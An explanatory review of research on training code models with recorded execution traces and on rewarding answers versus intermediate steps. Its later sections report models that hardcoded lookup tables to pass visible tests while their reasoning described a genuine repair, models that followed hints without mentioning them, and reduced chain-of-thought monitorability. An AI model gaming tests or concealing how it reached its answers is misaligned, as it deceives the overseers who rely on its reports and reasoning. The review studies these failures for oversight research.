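Many false steps in models' explanations are claims about a run the model never observed. An interpreter can record such runs exactly, for millions of programs. If a model learns from these recordings, the steps in its training examples come from real runs and are therefore true. The usual alternative is to have a strong model write explanations and keep those that reach the right answer, but these can contain false steps.

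A model trained on true examples may still write false steps. The accuracy of the steps has to be measured separately, but most projects report mainly whether the final answers improve.

### One run in three forms

Take the run of `isAcronym(['an', 'apple'], 'a')` again, which checks whether the words' first letters spell `s`. In the raw form, a tool records each line with all the variables after it:

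```
res = ''          words=['an','apple'], s='a', res=''
for w in words:   words=['an','apple'], s='a', res='', w='an'
res += w[0]       words=['an','apple'], s='a', res='a', w='an'
for w in words:   words=['an','apple'], s='a', res='a', w='apple'
res += w[0]       words=['an','apple'], s='a', res='aa', w='apple'
for w in words:   words=['an','apple'], s='a', res='aa', w='apple'
return res == s   returns False
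```

Two of the four variables never change, so a compact form lists only the changes:

```
res = ''          res=''
for w in words:   w='an'
res += w[0]       res='a'
for w in words:   w='apple'
res += w[0]       res='aa'
for w in words:   (no change)
return res == s   returns False
```

The third form is prose that another model writes from the record:

> `res` starts empty. The first word is "an", so `res` becomes "a". The second is "apple", so `res` becomes "aa". This is not equal to "a", so the function returns `False`.

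A script can check every value in the first two forms. The prose is closer to how models normally reason but harder to check.

*CodeAlchemy* uses a fourth kind of record, a log. A model adds 15 to 25 print statements to each program, and the log records their output. The researchers ran each program three times and discarded those with empty or inconsistent logs, about 75% of the total. This left 1.3 million programs in 14 languages, each with a log. The logged values are real, but they include only what the model's print statements output.

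### From scratchpads to world models

In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained models to write the program state after each line in a "scratchpad" before giving the output. In 2024, Ni and colleagues introduced a compact form of execution trace in NExT, a method that put these traces in the model's input to help it repair programs. SemCoder, from the same year, was trained on prose descriptions of program runs, but experts found that 16.1% of its correct answers on LiveCodeBench had flawed explanations.

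Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, compared several kinds of trace. They made about 300,000 Python functions executable by generating inputs for them, six per function on average, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the recorded runs. *CWM* describes a much larger dataset, with over 120 million traced functions as well as traces from contest solutions and the tests of real projects. Its traces list every variable but show two dots in place of unchanged values. They leave out global variables and effects outside the program. The dataset also includes 75 million prose descriptions of runs.

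In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) trained smaller models on about 80 million prose descriptions. The table shows the percentage of CRUXEval outputs that each model predicted correctly.

| Source | Model | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, compact form | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 79.7 |
| *CWM*, small-scale test | 8 billion parameters | 44.6 | 73.9 |
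| Maimon and colleagues, prose | Qwen2.5 3B | 37.5 | 68.0 |
| Maimon and colleagues, prose | Qwen2.5 7B | 48.5 | 75.5 |

Each model gained about 27 to 31 points. In the first row, part of the gain comes from writing any intermediate steps, because the comparison model had learned to give the output directly.

### Right outputs with a wrong step

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues report two scores: outcome accuracy, which measures whether the output is right, and process accuracy, which appears to also require every step to be right. With the compact form, outcome accuracy on CRUXEval was 79.7% and process accuracy was 76.6%. The 3.1-point difference means that about 4% of the right outputs came with at least one wrong step. The share was the same with the full form.

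This is much lower than the 43% to 55% that experts found for four small models on LiveCodeBench, but the programs and the standards differ. Some of the wrong steps may also be harmless, such as a wrong value in a variable that the program never uses again.

Correct outputs can come with a wrong step more often on longer runs. The researchers also tested functions with nested loops from MBPP. The published percentages fit a total of 93 functions. When the model also had to trace the helper functions that a program calls, six of its 75 correct outputs (8%) came with a wrong step. When it did not have to trace them, one of its 72 correct outputs did.

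Single-step accuracy does not show how errors are distributed across traces. With the full form, 86.4% of individual states were right, and a trace had about 11 lines. If mistakes were independent, only about a fifth of the traces would be entirely right, but 75.5% were. The mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of traces, probably because a model that gets one state wrong carries the error forward.

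*CWM* also measures the accuracy of individual steps. On CRUXEval, 96.9% of the program states that CWM wrote matched the real run exactly, as did 96.5% of the lines it listed as executed, and 88.0% of its outputs were correct. These are separate averages, so they don't show how many correct outputs followed a wrong state.

Maimon and colleagues scored only outputs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* acknowledges that a test can appear to pass "for incidental reasons" and suggests that the full simulation could reveal such cases. *StepCodeReasoner* (2026) checks steps as well as outputs. It reports that CodeReasoner-7B, an earlier model whose training rewarded only final answers, reached 85.6% accuracy on outputs but 63.5% on steps.

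### Errors added by the translation

Suppose the model that turns the `isAcronym` trace into prose wrongly writes that `res` becomes "ap". Since "ap" isn't equal to "a" either, the description still ends with `False`. *CWM* and Maimon and colleagues both used Qwen3-32B as the translator and discarded descriptions whose final output was wrong, but their filter would keep this one because its final output is correct.

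Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, give some idea of how often this happens. They used Qwen3-32B to rewrite traces and compared the results with those of CodeI/O, a method in which a model explains the run without being given a trace. They then used OpenAI's o3 to look for errors in 200 randomly chosen samples.

| Method | Right final output (%) | No error found in the steps (%) |
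|---|---|---|
| Prose written from a trace | 98.3 | 91.5 |
| Prose written without a trace (CodeI/O) | 87.3 | 73.0 |

Letting the model see the trace cut the share of flawed explanations from 27% to 8.5%. In one sample written without a trace, the model had to list the arrangements of the letters in "hrf". It wrote one of them as "rhn", though the string has no "n", and still gave the correct final list.

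If the 8.5% held for CWM's descriptions, the output filter would remove only the small share of flawed descriptions that give a wrong result, leaving about five million flawed ones among the 75 million. This is a rough estimate, because Jung and colleagues used different programs and prompts, and o3 may have missed errors or reported false ones. The caption of their table also attributes the figures to LiveBench, a general benchmark, while the text describes a check of the training data.

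A simpler safeguard is possible because every project that translates traces has the original record. A script could flag any value in the prose that never occurs in the trace. This would catch "ap", but not a real value attached to the wrong variable or a missing step. Omissions aren't always faults, though. *CWM* counts it as an advantage that prose can skip the repetitive parts of a loop, and "the loop reverses the string" is a better explanation than forty lines of states if it is true.

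A different concern is that Jung and colleagues prompted the translator to "pretend you are not given the execution trace" and to write as if it were tracing the code itself. The resulting text may be accurate, but it is not a faithful account of how the translator got the values, which it copied from the trace. The training data therefore contains fluent deductions that did not produce the values they state. Jung and colleagues scored their trained models only on final answers, so it is unclear whether the models learned to calculate the values or only to write in this manner.

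They translated the traces into prose because training on raw traces lowered benchmark scores. Qwen3-4B averaged 56.7% on a set of coding, maths and reasoning benchmarks before training, 36.4% after training on raw traces, and 58.5% after training on the prose.

### Long runs

A trace gets longer as the program runs, so a model that writes every state eventually runs out of context or loses track of the current step. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues tried a method they call a dynamic scratchpad, in which the model sees only the current state and replaces it with the next one. The state has to include the position in each loop. For a list such as `['an', 'apple', 'an']`, the value `w = 'an'` alone doesn't show whether the loop is at the first or last word.

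The dynamic scratchpad did worse than the compact form on CRUXEval's short functions (73.3% against 79.7%) but better on long runs. One test function counts how many steps a number takes to reach 1 under the Collatz rule (halve it if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1). Of nine inputs, the dynamic scratchpad got eight right, the compact form five, and the full form four, which was no more than a model that answered directly.

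On a four-bit binary counter, the dynamic version made 14,055 correct predictions in a row for the input 3,038, but it failed on the input 2,620. A four-bit counter has only 16 possible values, so many of the steps repeat the same few patterns. The test still shows that a single long chain of states can stay correct if the model doesn't have to keep the whole history.

Models can also learn to skip intermediate execution steps. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) trains them to predict the state after a debugger command, such as running to a breakpoint. Skipping makes explanations shorter, but Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy on CRUXEval from 73.3% to 60.8%.

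#### A correct state for an invented line

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested CWM on programs that do nothing but shuffle variables, like this one (with the variables renamed):

```python
x, y, z = 6, 6, 8
x, y, z = y, z, x
x, y, z = y, x, z
```

After the second line, the values are 6, 8 and 6. CWM got this right, then wrote the third line as `x, y, z = z, x, y`, which is not in the program. It gave 6, 6 and 8 as the result, which is correct for the invented line. The real third line gives 8, 6 and 6.

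Most of CWM's failures on long programs of this kind began with such a line, and its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. When Rahmani inserted the correct line at each step, so that CWM only had to work out the states, it was right 90% of the time after 128 steps. The model could compute the states but lost track of which line came next. These programs are an extreme case because they consist of many nearly identical lines.

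### Simulation or the style of simulation

Rahmani's example suggests that CWM's written states contribute to its answers, at least for programs too long to work out without intermediate steps. The states after the invented line followed from it, which made the final answer wrong. In contrast, several models in *Breaking the Chain* often kept their own answer when someone altered the trace. A direct test of CWM would be to edit one state in its trace of an ordinary function and see whether the output changes.

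The errors on strings point to a limit of the simulation. CWM was right on all 70 programs that nested five operations on numbers, lists, sets and other non-string types. With string operations, its accuracy fell from 75% for two nested functions to 25% for five. Rahmani had kept only string functions that CWM handled well on their own, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. If errors were independent, accuracy on five nested functions would be about 79%, compared with the 25% observed.

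The likely cause is that a model reads text in chunks, and the same characters can be split differently depending on their neighbours. The separator `-.` is one chunk on its own but not within `a-.-.b`, so the model may fail to find it there. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also traced most of their models' CRUXEval errors to string indexing and basic string methods. A model can therefore write a perfectly formatted trace with a wrong string value, and a reader who trusts the format may not notice.

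Evidence that the skill transfers to other work is weak. In the small-scale test behind *CWM*, adding traces raised output prediction by 29 points but barely changed the score for fixing problems in real projects (18.6% before, 18.4% after). Armengol-Estapé and colleagues found no conclusive gain in writing code. Rahmani cites a study by Zhang and colleagues in which traces of human-written functions sometimes hurt performance, which may mean that models match the format of a trace without learning what the code does. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) trained QwQ-32B on prose traces, but this didn't overcome its failures on tasks that required running an algorithm and then reversing it.

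CWM's scores on CRUXEval give another reason for caution. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 87.3% when it wrote traces and 83.3% when it reasoned in prose. Reinforcement learning raised the prose score to 94.3% and left the trace score almost unchanged. The training rewarded only final results, and the gain came in prose, where a script can't check the steps.

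## Reinforcement learning: rewarding the answer or the steps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts at a task, a script scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. For output prediction, the simplest score depends only on the answer. For example, after a model had supervised training on prose traces, Maimon and colleagues gave it a reward of +1 if its predicted output matched the real one and −1 if it didn't.

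### One score for the whole text

Suppose a model makes four attempts at `isAcronym(['an', 'apple'], 'a')`. Two trace the run correctly and answer `False`. The third claims that `res` ends as "ap" and also answers `False`. The fourth answers `True`. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

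The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so the first three attempts each get an advantage of +0.58 and the fourth gets −1.73. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Training therefore encourages the false sentence about "ap" as much as the true sentences in the other two rewarded attempts.

According to *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of methods for training AI agents, rewarding only the final answer is popular because checking it is easy and usually objective, while judgements about steps can be subjective and inconsistent. These problems matter less for code, because an interpreter can check a claimed program state as objectively as an output.

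The case for answer rewards is that false steps usually do more damage than the one about "ap". On a long run, a wrong value tends to carry forward and spoil the output, so attempts with false steps lose more often. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being false, mistakes are independent, and half of them don't affect the answer:

| Steps in the run | Right answers | Right answers that contain a false step |
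|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 61% | 40% |

A model that stopped making mistakes would gain 39 points on the long runs and almost nothing on the short ones, so the reward pushes towards true steps mainly on long runs. It puts no direct pressure on harmless false steps, which appear in many of the right answers on long runs. But a habit such as copying values carefully would reduce both harmful and harmless mistakes, so the harmless ones could become rarer as a side effect.

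### Step accuracy after answer-only training

*StepCodeReasoner* measured steps and outputs in the same replies. GPT-4o inserted print statements into the CRUXEval functions, about three per function, and the models had to predict each printed value before giving the output. All the models in the table have 7 billion parameters. The last column is an estimate that assumes every function prints the same number of values.

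| Training | Steps right (%) | Outputs right (%) | Right outputs with a wrong step, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, no further training | 51.2 | 75.2 | 32 |
| CodeReasoner, answer reward | 63.5 | 85.6 | 26 |
| Supervised, then answer reward | 66.3 | 84.5 | 22 |
| Supervised, then step reward | 80.7 | 91.6 | 12 |

In functions with right outputs, at least about 26% of CodeReasoner's steps were wrong. Overall, 36.5% of its steps were wrong, and functions with wrong outputs contain 14.4% of all steps. Even if every step in those functions was wrong, the other wrong steps, 22.1% of all steps, must be in functions with right outputs, which contain 85.6% of all steps.

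The paper attributes the gap between steps and outputs to answer-only reward. But the gap was widest before any of this training, at 24 points, and both models trained with an answer reward had better steps than the original. Their supervised training may explain some or all of that improvement. The evidence that answer reward leaves steps unchecked comes from the last two rows, where rewarding the steps raised step accuracy by another 14 points.

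These two rows are also the fairest comparison, since both models had practised the format with printed values. The gain in outputs is less certain, because another table in the same paper gives 88.0% instead of 84.5% for what seems to be the same answer-reward model on the same benchmark. The higher figure would halve the gain.

#### How the steps earn credit

Each correct value earns credit, and it earns more if the values after it are also correct:

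credit = correct × (1 + share of later values that are correct)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0. The first of three values in a run receives a credit of 2 if the model gets all three right, and 1 if it gets only the first right. The method adds 0.3 times this credit to the usual comparison with other attempts.

Even with a reward for every step, at least about 12% of the right outputs in the paper's results came with a wrong value. This contradicts the paper's claim that such a reward effectively removes the possibility of a right answer from flawed reasoning. The reward also doesn't directly cover the prose between the printed values, and GPT-4o had instructions not to put print statements inside loops. A model could therefore misdescribe every pass through a loop without losing any reward, as long as it gave the right values afterwards.

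The advantage also disappears if the model doesn't write the values out. When it had to answer directly, it averaged 84.8% on CRUXEval and 77.0% on LiveCodeBench, slightly below CodeReasoner's 86.0% and 77.7%. When it wrote the values out, it scored 91.1% and 86.5%.

### Questions made from a trace

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, reward steps in a different way. A script turns the recorded run of a program into questions of two kinds:

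- Control-flow questions ask which line runs next, for example after an `if` or at the end of a pass through a loop.
- Data-flow questions ask for a variable's value and type after a line that changes it.

For `isAcronym`, a control-flow question could ask what runs right after the `for` line runs for the third time. The answer is `return res == s`. A data-flow question could ask for `res` after `res += w[0]` runs for the second time, and the answer is `'aa'; str`. The model gets up to ten questions about a program, 7.8 on average, and answers them in the same reply as the output. The reward is:

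reward = 2 × ((1 − α) × output + α × questions)

"Output" is 1 if the predicted output is right and 0 otherwise, and "questions" is the share of questions answered correctly. Tang and colleagues set α to 0.5, so the reward is the sum of the two. A reply with the right output gets 1.75 if it answers six of eight questions correctly and 1.25 if it answers two. A reward based only on the output would be the same for both replies.

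They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on short Python programs written by another model, keeping only programs whose output Qwen predicted correctly at most three times in ten before this training. In the table, "answer reward" means a reward for correct outputs and, in the reverse task, for correct inputs. The numbers are percentages.

| Test | Before training | Answer reward | Supervised, then answer reward | Supervised, then step questions |
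|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, output | 61.0 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 85.6 |
| CRUXEval, input | 66.0 | 76.5 | 84.3 | 81.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, output | 58.0 | 72.2 | 81.0 | 82.3 |
| REval, does the line run? | 78.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| REval, value and type | 51.7 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| REval, next line | 49.7 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 73.0 |
| REval, output | 60.3 | 77.3 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| Average | 60.8 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 80.8 |

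Rewarding only the answer, with no supervised training and no questions about steps, raised accuracy on variables from 51.7% to 65.1%. This is the best evidence in these studies that rewarding answers makes a model more accurate about the steps. But accuracy on the next line hardly changed and stayed near 51% even when supervised training came first.

The questions raised next-line accuracy by almost 22 points, which accounts for more than two thirds of the gain in the average. Output prediction improved by only one or two points, and input prediction fell by three. On 241 programs that use external libraries, output prediction rose from 62.5% to 64.7%, a gain of about five programs.

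#### Rewarding one kind of question

Tang and colleagues also trained versions that still had to answer both kinds of question but earned credit for only one.

| Questions that earned credit | CRUXEval, output | REval, value and type | REval, next line | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.0 | 80.8 |
| Control flow only | 84.1 | 68.8 | 74.7 | 79.9 |
| Data flow only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 54.6 | 78.1 |

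Each kind of question mostly improved the skill it tested. The three versions predict outputs about equally well, but their next-line scores differ by 20 points, so a good output score is weak evidence that a model knows which lines run. The weight given to the questions, α, mattered much less, and changing it to 0.25 or 0.75 moved the average by less than 0.2 points.

Some of the gain on next-line questions may come from practice with the format. The training questions closely resemble REval's, and the model must copy the next line character for character. Tang and colleagues didn't test next-line knowledge in any other form.

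Another limitation is that the reward depends only on the answers to the questions, not on the reasoning before them, so a model could write a false sentence about `res` and still earn credit for answering `'aa'; str`.

### Lookup tables described as debugging

Rewarding the answer can also favour reasoning that describes a different solution from the one the model delivers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (May 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to repair buggy contest programs. The prompt included some of the tests, and the reward depended on passing them. A model can pass them by repairing the program or by writing a lookup table that returns the expected answer for each visible test.

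The model learned the second method. Its pass rate rose to nearly 100% on the visible tests but levelled off at about 32% on the hidden tests. Lookup tables became more common as training went on, but the chain of thought almost never mentioned them.

In one case, the program had to decide whether a small grid appears inside a larger one. The prompt listed eight tests and warned against hardcoding them. The model's reasoning repeated a criticism about unhandled edge cases eleven times, then recommended a sliding window and error handling. The code it submitted had no sliding window and instead checked whether the input matched one of the eight tests.

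#### Four changes to training

The researchers tried four remedies that change how the model learns from its scored attempts but leave the attempts and rewards the same. They wanted the answer to depend on the chain of thought instead of directly on the prompt. A reply counts as stating the shortcut if its chain of thought contains the lookup code.

| Training | What changes | How often the chain of thought states the lookup table |
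|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | Almost never |
| Gradient mask | Training can't strengthen the direct link from prompt to answer | Almost never |
| Update mask | The answer can't read the prompt directly while the model learns from the attempt | Much more often than plain |
| FACT | Training disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt | Much more often than plain |
| CoT gradient | Only the chain of thought directly shapes the update | Much more often than plain, and most steadily |

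The pass rates were about the same for all five, nearly 100% on visible tests and about 32% on hidden ones, so none of the remedies stopped the cheating. An LLM judge, asked whether the reasoning revealed the shortcut, gave similar results. With the CoT gradient, the judge found that nearly all the replies that cheated revealed the shortcut. A 12-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

However, it is generous to count these replies as open about the shortcut. In the grid example, the three more successful remedies all produced reasoning that contained the lookup table, but each introduced it as "a corrected version". One reply described real bugs in the program, its wrong dimensions and loop ranges, and then hardcoded the tests. The shortcut is visible in the code in the reasoning, but someone who reads only the prose will think the model repaired the program.

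Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to treating every omission as unfaithful, because a chain of thought compresses a large computation into a short text and has to leave things out. In some of their settings, which didn't involve code, giving models more room to write raised how often they mentioned a hint to as much as 90%. This objection is weaker for the lookup tables, because the plainly trained model had room to repeat itself eleven times and still described a method that its code doesn't use.

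#### Silence without a shortcut in training

The code repair task offered an easy way to cheat, but most training tasks may not. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* also trained Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary maths problems without hints, then tested it with wrong hints added. As plain training went on, the model became less likely to mention a hint it had followed. With the CoT gradient, it mentioned the hint at least implicitly in about 90% of such replies, and its accuracy without hints was as good as after plain training. Rewarding only answers can therefore make a model's reasoning less open even when the training problems contain no hints. This has not been tested with misleading comments in code.

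*Believe it or Not* describes a more extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model that answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with hints and 38% without them, yet never mentioned a hint. Its developers deliberately trained it to behave this way, using reinforcement learning. The result shows that such a model is possible, but not that ordinary answer rewards often produce one.

### The strongest reasoning models

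The step accuracies above come from models with 7 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for 500 training steps, probably a tiny amount compared with the training of a leading commercial model. Nobody seems to have published a comparable 2026 measurement of the steps that such a model writes about code. The experts who found flaws in only 0.2% of GPT-5.2's right answers read the explanations given with those answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's state scores come from separate questions.

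It is also hard to predict from the small models what a measurement would find. Training on harder programs with longer runs should penalize more false steps, because more of them would lead to wrong answers. But stronger models may also get more answers right without relying on the steps they write, as Qwen3 235B seemed to do when researchers edited its traces. In those cases, a false step would not reduce the reward.

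OpenAI said in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Monitoring means reading the chain of thought to find out what a model is doing, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability differs from validity, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* uses to mean that the steps form a sound line of reasoning. A chain of thought that consists only of `'a'`, `'aa'`, `False` is hard to follow even though every value in it is correct for `isAcronym`, and a fluent paragraph about "ap" is easy to follow even though it is false. We therefore can't infer from OpenAI's statement how often Astra's steps about code are true. Finding that out would require comparing the values in its chain of thought with recorded runs of the code, including in cases where its answer was right.
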